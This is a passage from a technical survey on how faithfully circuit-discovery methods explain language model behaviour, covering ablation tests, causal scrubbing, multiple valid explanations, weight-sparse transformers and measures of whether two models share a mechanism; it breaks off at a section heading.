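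Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices affect which circuit a search returns. Mahale ran gradient-based searches for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings from published code, and 7,561 of these produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined edges in common.

Mahale's motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, at 28%, to late layers. Fixing the score used to evaluate circuits reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but the statements still differed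 in 59% of pairs.

Part of this disagreement arises because the circuits ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge one overlaps it by only 5% on this measure. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the statements still differed on layers for 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but two analysts using reasonable settings could easily disagree about where the model performs the task.

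### How a false circuit can pass

Even with settings that suit the question, a circuit can pass because its errors cancel. Suppose four components add the following amounts to a logit difference, and everything else adds nothing:

| P | Q | R | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Someone proposes Q alone as the circuit. Ablating the other three leaves a score of 2, the same as the full model's, so Q is sufficient. Ablating only Q leaves 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, the same as ablating everything, so Q is also necessary. Completeness requires only these two comparisons for a circuit with one member, so Q is complete. It is also minimal, because removing it drops the circuit's score from 2 to 0.

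Q therefore passes all four tests perfectly, although P contributes more than Q does. The circuit made of P and T has no component in common with Q, yet it also scores 2 and passes all four. The completeness test misses the error because it ablates members of the circuit but never separates the components outside it. Ablating those components one or two at a time shows that they matter:

| Kept along with Q | Score |
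|---|---|
| nothing | 2 |
| P | 5 |
| R | 0 |
| T | 1 |
| P and R | 3 |
| P and T | 4 |
| R and T | −1 |
| P, R and T | 2 |

Ablating only R and T raises the score to 5, and ablating only P lowers it to −1, which means the model then favours the wrong answer. If P, R and T were irrelevant, all eight scores would be 2.

This suggests a stricter standard, under which every set that contains the circuit must reproduce the model's output:

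F(S) ≈ F(M) for every S with C ⊆ S ⊆ M

In the example, only the full set of four components meets this standard. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets the same standard for parts of weight matrices.

A researcher needs to test completeness as well as the stricter all-supersets standard, because the all-supersets test varies only what is outside the circuit, while completeness varies what is inside. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing just one of them passes the all-supersets test, because adding the other never changes the score. The completeness test reveals the omission, because the model still produces the behaviour when the experimenter ablates the circuit.

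*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example of how ablating everything outside a circuit differs from ablating parts of it. A small language model had to close the bracket after "<u,v". Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the full model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers ran a proposed circuit with everything outside it removed, the same ablation left the probability at about 1.000. The isolated circuit evidently did not depend on layer 1 in the way the model did.

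They also searched for the smallest circuit that predicts the bracket when everything else is removed. It had 14 parts, and it failed completely when an adversary chose which outside parts to remove and by how much. When they included adversarial tests in the search, they found a circuit with 162 parts for predicting the bracket earlier in the same text.

Nobody can check the stricter standard in full. For the IOI circuit, that would mean testing about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets of the 118 heads outside it. The standard can also be too strict, because an adversary can combine many tiny, otherwise harmless effects until they change the answer. The researchers propose requiring a circuit to withstand the ablations that someone would realistically perform, but say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

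### How normalisation amplifies what remains

The final normalisation offsets part of the loss when an experimenter removes one head. It can inflate a circuit's score much more when zero ablation removes most of the residual stream.

For example, suppose the circuit's components write a vector of length 3 that points directly towards the right answer, and all other components together write a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole stream has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. After normalisation, the part favouring the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6. If the experimenter zeroes everything else, that part becomes 3/3 = 1, so the circuit gets 167% of the full model's score even though its components still write the same vector.

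The effect can also hide missing components. A circuit that contains only half of the relevant contribution, a vector of length 1.5, would on its own score 1.5/1.5 = 1 too.

| Method | Full contribution (length 3) | Half the contribution (length 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everything else | 167% | 167% |
| Zero everything else, but keep the intact run's normalisation factor | 100% | 50% |
| Replace everything else with its mean, if it is the same on every prompt | 100% | 59% |

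If every component outside the circuit outputs zero, normalisation discards the length of the circuit's output and keeps only its direction. Using the normalisation factor from the intact run restores the correct scale at the output. Mean ablation also helps, because the replaced components still add their average vectors to the residual stream, which keeps it near its usual size.

The effect is rarely this pure in real circuits, because experimenters often leave the token embeddings or some MLP blocks in place. But the same rescaling happens before every head and MLP block, so it can also change what the circuit's own components compute. The small amplification from zeroing one name mover therefore can't be used to predict what happens when an experimenter zeroes nearly everything.

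### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far can show that a component matters but not what it does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that tests both together. The researcher hypothesises what each important component represents, then replaces the component's value with its value on another input that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not worsen the model's performance.

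Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers and must decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. One run of the test could go as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
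2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should represent only the answer, so draw another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), to stand in for the reference when computing D.
3. To compute D, draw separate inputs for A and B. A's input must match (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, so (4, 1, 9) will do. B's must match it on the second number, so (2, 3, 5) will do.
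4. For anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C, use the value from a random input.
5. Continue back to the inputs, compute the model's output from this mixture and record the loss.

The experimenter repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the intact model's. If A responded to the exact size of the first number, swapping 8 for 4 would change A's value and probably raise the loss.

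Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial accounts of how three heads perform this check scored 88% and 84%. Combining them gave a more specific hypothesis, which allowed more replacements and scored 72%. A single run under that hypothesis could mix values from up to 51 inputs.

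The method also helped researchers improve an explanation of induction heads, which are usually said to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance of a two-layer model. When the researchers let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and allowed information to flow along some additional paths, the score rose to 86%.

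### Whether causal scrubbing is too strict

A commenter on the original post worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a real circuit. Many replacements happen in the same run, so small errors in a mostly correct account can accumulate through the layers. Two inputs must also match exactly on the stated feature, so if a component represents a continuous quantity, the method doesn't allow swapping inputs whose values are almost the same. Redwood Research considers this requirement inconsistent with its practice of accepting hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly.

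One of the developers of causal scrubbing later defended its strictness, arguing that explanations score badly because they really are incomplete. The developer added that one reason few researchers adopted the method is that it makes their explanations look bad, and that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic did quite well on a similar test, so a good explanation can pass.

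It is harder to know what an intermediate score means. The same developer admitted being wrong about this and wrote of the results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% could come from one serious error or many minor omissions. The developer proposed checking whether an explanation also helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Scores are easier to interpret when used to compare two hypotheses about the same model, as with the rise from 35% to 86%.

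Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. If two features always occur together in the data, it cannot show which one a component represents. A hypothesis can also score well when it omits components that suppress the right answer, much as Q passed in the cancellation example. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to expose what it leaves out.

### Several explanations for the same network

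Even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the possible circuits. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The first of their two approaches to the network started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in every way consistent with its values. This gave 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

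One study started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate results. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so this causal test could not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

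As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate how many circuits a careful researcher would be unable to rule out. A circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs on its own, which tests only sufficiency. The counts can include circuits that contain one another, and the all-supersets standard would probably reject many of the circuits counted. The networks also had far more capacity than one logic gate requires. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates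 were added, up to about four. A language model has to share its components among a vast number of tasks, which may limit the number of possible explanations for each task.

Evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in pretrained language models. Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues, who found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. Yavuz's own experiments used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in most cases.

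Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data. The result shows that the answer can be changed in several ways, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model has several ways of producing it.

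### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. A pragmatic one is that an explanation need only predict the model's behaviour and allow people to control it. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another response is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for every component it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation helps less, because simplicity did not identify a single explanation in their experiments, and having one fewer neuron is a poor reason to prefer a completely different algorithm.

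Different circuits might also be alternative descriptions of the same computation. Mahale regards this as the strongest objection to the study of IOI circuits, and cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found such cases. But the outputs of Mahale's circuits agreed only about 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. This answers the objection for those circuits, but many had only 10 edges and the smallest disagreed more, so some may have been poor circuits.

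The pragmatic response is less useful for comparing a dense model with a sparse copy. If a model has many valid circuits, two searches of the same model may return different ones. A difference between the dense model's circuit and the copy's is therefore evidence of a changed mechanism only if both circuits have passed the same tests and they differ more than circuits from repeated searches of the dense model do.

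## Models trained with sparse weights and the circuits found in them

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to isolate partly because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. One hypothesis, known as superposition, is that a dense network uses its limited number of neurons to approximate a much larger network whose computations are more separate. To avoid this problem, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to few others, and then searched for the circuits behind simple behaviours (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). This should be the most favourable setting for finding circuits by ablation. But these models were not derived from dense ones, so the results cannot show whether a sparse copy of a dense model keeps the original's mechanism.

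### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the GPT-2 design, in most experiments with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code generated by two GPT-4 models. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the code keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.

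Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which two may be nonzero. The weights start at 0.90, −0.05, 0 and 0, and an update changes them to 0.89, −0.03, 0.04 and 0.01. The code keeps 0.89 and 0.04, so the third weight replaces the second. Unlike a model pruned after training, the network can therefore change which connections it uses as it learns.

Training begins with all weights nonzero, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run, or longer for the largest, sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The only dense part is a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

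At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training usually improved the predictions but made the circuits larger.

### From tasks to circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=". In others, it must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two, or whether to open a file for reading or writing based on the file's name.

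The nodes of a sparse model's circuit are much smaller than the heads and MLP blocks of the IOI circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

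They selected the nodes by training on/off masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. A removed node is fixed at its mean value over the pretraining data, for every token and every prompt. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%. They tuned the search separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time. They also rescaled and shifted the finished circuit's logits, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

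The task loss compares the circuit's output with the right answer, so a circuit can reach the target loss of 0.15 without reproducing the model's mistakes, or even when the model itself can't do the task. Edge Pruning and ACDC can instead compare the circuit's output with the intact model's predictions.

### Circuit size, necessity and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining losses. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

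Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons in a dense model all read from the same ten channels, all 100 connections count as edges, but in a sparse model most of these connections don't exist. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to follow, but having 16 times fewer edges doesn't show that the sparse model uses 16 times fewer neurons.

The circuits also passed a test of necessity, because ablating their few nodes severely damaged performance on the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise describes the connections of the quotation-mark circuit as sufficient and necessary. These tests can't rule out a circuit whose errors happen to cancel, like the invented circuit Q described earlier.

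For the same capability, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones, both to train and to run. Much of this gap arises because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its specialised block-multiplying units, but only about 60 trillion with its other units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but consider it impossible for sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

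They therefore don't expect to build frontier models this way. In his 2025 forum post announcing the paper, Leo Gao wrote that the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Even a model of that size is far off. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called it challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

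### The quotation-mark circuit

The simplest of the circuits worked out by hand predicts the quotation mark that closes a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it uses five residual stream channels, two neurons and one attention head. The table shows how the signal travels from the opening mark to the prediction.

| Step | Position | Component | If the string opened with a double quote | If it opened with a single quote |
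|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening quote | Token embedding | writes to one channel | writes to another channel |
| 2 | Opening quote | "Quote detector" neuron | positive | positive |
| 3 | Opening quote | "Quote type" neuron | positive | negative |
| 4 | Last token | Attention head | copies the positive value | copies the negative value |
| 5 | Last token | Output | double quote | single quote |

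The head uses the detector as its key and the type neuron as its value. At the last token, its query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, the only earlier token with a large key, and copies the type signal from that position.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the pretraining data. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore preserved about 82% of the query's contribution, which supports their description but leaves some variation unexplained.

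The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so these components probably have other functions too. One node in the circuit has a consistent meaning across the pretraining data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the researchers chose this node as a good example, and others in the circuit are less consistent.

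### Predicting failures from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit allowed a stronger test, because it could be used to predict mistakes that the full model should make. The correct choice between "]" and "]]" depends on whether the list is nested. An early attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting.

Suppose the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 with one opening bracket and 0.2 with two, so the later head can distinguish the two cases. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is lower than the average for a short flat list. A model that works this way should close long nested lists with too few brackets. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make it close the list with too many.

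Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The errors on long lists, which they call context dilution, occurred in the full model and the pruned circuit, and varied with the strength of the averaged signal. These results are better evidence than a low task loss, because the search did not select the circuit for making these mistakes.

The description of the circuit as 7 nodes and 4 edges is incomplete. The circuit was extracted by hand, and in a few places a component that seemed redundant was removed and another was rescaled to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons left out of the description have another 1,217.

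The researchers could only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type. One head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that value. Interpreting each of the three circuits took about a day, and the researchers had chosen these tasks because they looked simple.

### What mean ablation leaves untested

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation, which tries only one value per node, is a weaker test of faithfulness than causal scrubbing. In their early experiments, replacing the ablated nodes' values with values from other inputs made the test much harder to pass, even without the rest of the causal scrubbing procedure.

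The other part of that test swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. To approximate it, they allowed each node in a circuit only two values, one for "on" and one for "off". The circuits still worked for some tasks but not all. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node has different levels for being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

For ablation, the researchers still prefer the mean to values from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a paired replacement would leave the name in place. The circuit could then omit the part of the model that copies it. Circuits selected with paired replacements scored well but seemed unsatisfactory when the researchers examined them.

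They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unusual internal state should damage performance much more often than it helps. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but training a mask selects for low loss, so it can find the rare combinations of ablations that do help.

### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale and found evidence of this problem. The models have two layers and learned from simple children's stories. One is dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three are wider, but have between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. Drori searched for circuits for three tasks:

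- Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- A simpler form of IOI, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- Ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend on counting edges.

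An important difference in the pruning method was that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their mean, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori later suggested that using the mean might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for the task of matching pronouns to names.

#### A circuit for a nonsense task

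Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when". There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit had only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

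The difference in size is some evidence that pruning finds real structure more easily. But a small circuit with a low loss evidently doesn't show that the model performs the task. Drori also points to earlier work on image recognition, in which masks alone turned networks with random weights into fairly good classifiers. By removing the right nodes, a search can create a computation that the full network doesn't perform.

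Comparing the circuit's score with the full model's, rather than only with a target loss, would expose this particular error, because the full model should do very badly on the nonsense task.

#### Parts that work differently after pruning

The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but the circuit contains none of its query or key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token.

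The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If only the name has a nonzero value, v, then attention of 1 on the name gives an output of v, and equal attention over eight tokens gives v/8, which is weaker but carries the same information about gender. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

Other nodes changed their meaning. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned IOI circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question, so it could not have helped choose the punctuation. In both cases, a label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model.

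Drori also ablated nodes one at a time and checked whether each circuit contained the 20 whose ablation did the most damage. All the circuits examined did poorly on this test, but Drori doesn't consider this strong evidence against them. Many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs with no clear pattern. They may only keep the network's activations in their normal range, as a constant would.

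### Circuits that follow a different rule

The clearest failure concerns the simplified IOI task. Drori selected circuits using only prompts in which the two people have different genders. Two rules then give the right answer every time, but they disagree when both people have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
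| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" (both male) | him | her | him |

The full model gets 89% of the mixed-gender prompts right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. The second rule may still influence it somewhat, which could explain part of the drop.

Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability because they followed the second rule, while others generalised much better. A single run could therefore produce either kind of circuit, and the task loss would not show which.

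Scoring the circuits against the full model's predictions might not solve this, because a circuit that follows the second rule can match those predictions closely on mixed-gender prompts. The researcher also needs prompts on which the two rules give different answers, and can write them only after thinking of the rule that the circuit may be following.

### Freezing the normalisation

The final normalisation was one suspected cause, because it can mask the effect of missing components by enlarging what remains. Drori found that the residual stream was smaller in the pruned models, so the normalisation enlarged it more.

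To remove this advantage, Drori first ran the full model on each batch of prompts and saved the factors by which it divides its activations. The pruned model then had to use those factors instead of calculating its own. At the same task loss, the circuits became much larger, which suggests that the earlier ones relied on the enlargement.

Larger circuits were not always more faithful. Freezing the factors produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that the search settings may be the reason. For each model and task, all 100 runs used the same settings, chosen in a single tuning sweep, so either model's result could reflect a lucky or unlucky choice. Drori still considers freezing the right approach, though it evidently doesn't fully solve the problem.

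Another commenter, who had seen similar failures in a different kind of pruned graph, attributed them to ablating everything outside the circuit at once, which lets the search choose ablations whose effects cancel. The commenter's remedy is to let an adversary choose which outside nodes to ablate, making one choice for a whole batch of prompts so that the adversary can't exploit noise in individual prompts. This method resembles the adversarial test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

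### Which claims the criticism affects

Drori stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues support their different claims with different evidence, so a flaw in pruning may not weaken all of them.

Shortcuts created by pruning would most affect the comparison of circuit sizes, because the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss could be smaller than the part of the model that normally produces the behaviour. The size of this error could differ between dense and sparse models. Drori's sparse models, for example, are 8 to 32 times wider than the dense one, which gives the search many more nodes from which to build a shortcut. Drori proposes improving the pruning method first and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

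The hand-checked circuits are better supported. Gao and colleagues verified their descriptions of individual nodes with manual patching experiments, and they used the bracket circuit to correctly predict errors in the unpruned model. They also used mean ablation and larger models, so the failures Drori found may not occur at the same rate in their work. But results from three circuits don't show that the circuits for the rest of the 20 tasks are accurate.

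Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also provide evidence for sparse training. The rules they found for single weights held up far more often in sparse models than in dense ones. They studied no pruned circuits, so a search could not have assembled a convenient combination of ablations. They used one of the models from Gao and colleagues and a sparse and a dense model from Drori. About a quarter of the sparse-model weights with a relatively large effect on the loss had a reliable rule.

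The scores were also more stable in the sparse models, where 85–90% of the variation reflected lasting differences between weights and the rest depended on which text the researchers used. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, lasting differences accounted for 47% of the variation.

For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for several of these weights concern numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. But the rules rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none means "inside an open string", which the quotation-mark circuit has to track. Individual weights can therefore be easier to interpret in a sparse model, even though the search for complete circuits remains unreliable.

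### Whether sparse and dense models work alike

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse and dense models separately and compared those with similar losses. They also trained some sparse models to match an existing dense model, which allows a more direct comparison. They give two pieces of evidence that the separately trained sparse and dense models have similar mechanisms.

First, the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard or easy to predict whatever mechanism a model uses. For example, an unfamiliar name is hard to guess, and the closing bracket of a short list is easy.

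Context dilution is more informative because the researchers predicted the error from the sparse model's circuit and then found it in dense models of similar capability. Like the sparse model, the dense models may judge nesting by averaging over the context. But other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists, and the shared error doesn't show which components cause it in a dense model.

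Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the circuits themselves. They trained the same transformer design at several levels of sparsity by keeping only the largest weights. The task was to predict the next step of a short logical proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, after reinforcement learning on harder proofs.

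Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit and divided the number of shared heads by the number that appeared in either list. On proofs that both models solved, this overlap was 0.67 when the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, but 0.03 when ties were broken at random. Many heads had equal scores, so using numerical order inflated the overlap by favouring the same head numbers in both models.

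Low overlap between head numbers doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Heads in the same layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two separately trained models could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads.

Sheng and Fu also grouped connections by layer, component type and whether they also appear in the circuits for simpler proofs, then compared the groups. This measure doesn't depend on how heads are numbered. The overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random selection weighted by score. But the measure may be too coarse to detect a shared mechanism. Repeated searches of the same model overlapped by 0.78–0.80, and a random baseline for that comparison reached 0.75–0.77 at 75% sparsity.

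In one pair of circuits they examined closely, the dense and sparse models carried out the same general steps with different components. In each model, a head selected an earlier part of the proof, copied information to the current position and passed it to MLP neurons that raised the score of the right step. This suggests a similar mechanism, but the description is so general that it would also fit the quotation-mark circuit.

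## What it means for one model to keep another's mechanism

Two models can follow the same general steps, such as copying a fact and raising the score of an answer, but differ in almost every detail. A claim that a sparse model has "kept" its dense parent's mechanism can therefore mean at least five things, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What is the same in both models | How to test it |
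|---|---|
| Outputs on test data | Compare predictions on familiar kinds of input |
| Outputs on unfamiliar data | Compare predictions on new kinds of input |
| Internal representations | Measure how similarly the two models arrange the same inputs internally |
| The algorithm, possibly in other components | Identify the intermediate results and how each model combines them |
| Responses to matched interventions | Change corresponding internal values in both models and compare the effects |

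The order is only approximate. For example, two models can use the same algorithm although a standard measure finds their representations almost unrelated.

### Outputs on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified this layer by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys varied most on the training data.

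With four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A different simplification, which made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. There it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

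Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The largest appeared when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, left 75% of the model's correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so testing on a single unfamiliar dataset may not reveal a difference.

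One explanation is that a feature can matter on new inputs but vary little in the training data, so a method that keeps the strongest features discards it. These simplifications affected only one layer or head of small models. But developers often use activations on a sample of data to decide what to prune, so they also risk removing features that matter on new inputs.

### Similar representations

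Even models that give the same output on every possible input can have very different internal values. A common way to compare these values is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to networks of different widths and designs. The experimenter runs both models on the same inputs and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean:

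CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means the models arrange the inputs the same way, and 0 means the arrangements are unrelated. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains, but rescaling individual neurons does.

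Suppose two values, a and b, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One network's neurons store 10a and b, while another's store a and 10b. In both, the next layer divides the enlarged value by 10, so the networks compute the same function in the same way. Their CKA score is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the score can come arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function.

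CKA can also be too high. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high after researchers removed part of a model's representations, even when accuracy had dropped by over 15 percent. In another experiment, however, changing the representation of a single input reduced the CKA of two identical copies almost to zero. CKA also approached 1 as networks became wider, so a high score for a sparse model is hard to interpret without the score between two ordinary models of the same width.

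### The same algorithm

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes models with similar representations but different algorithms. Each model reads some items and must then produce the same number of responses. A recurrent network, which passes a single state from one token to the next, stores the number in that state. The transformers recompute it from the earlier tokens at every step. The networks' hidden states scored higher on CKA, a measure of similarity, than Grant thinks justified, and attempts to transfer the number from one network to the other had a low success rate.

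Conversely, one algorithm can run on different components. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they built 100 transformers with different designs and weights. All were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy couldn't distinguish sorting from counting.

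Sun and Toneva's method can tell the algorithms apart without naming them. It changes parts of a model that don't affect the task, then checks whether the altered model's representations are closer to those of the original or of a second model. If both models use the same algorithm, each should be the closer one about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The sorting programs scored an average of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs. On IOI, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families but 0.13 across them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. But Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts to change, so the method doesn't replace a circuit search.

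A simpler test is to ablate each head in both models and correlate the drops in logit difference. This suits a pruned copy, in which L9H9 is what remains of the parent's L9H9, but not a distilled model with fewer layers. A function that has moved can also look lost, as with a Greater-Than head that sits elsewhere in a compressed copy of GPT-2. Equal drops also don't show that two heads pass on the same information.

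### Interchange interventions

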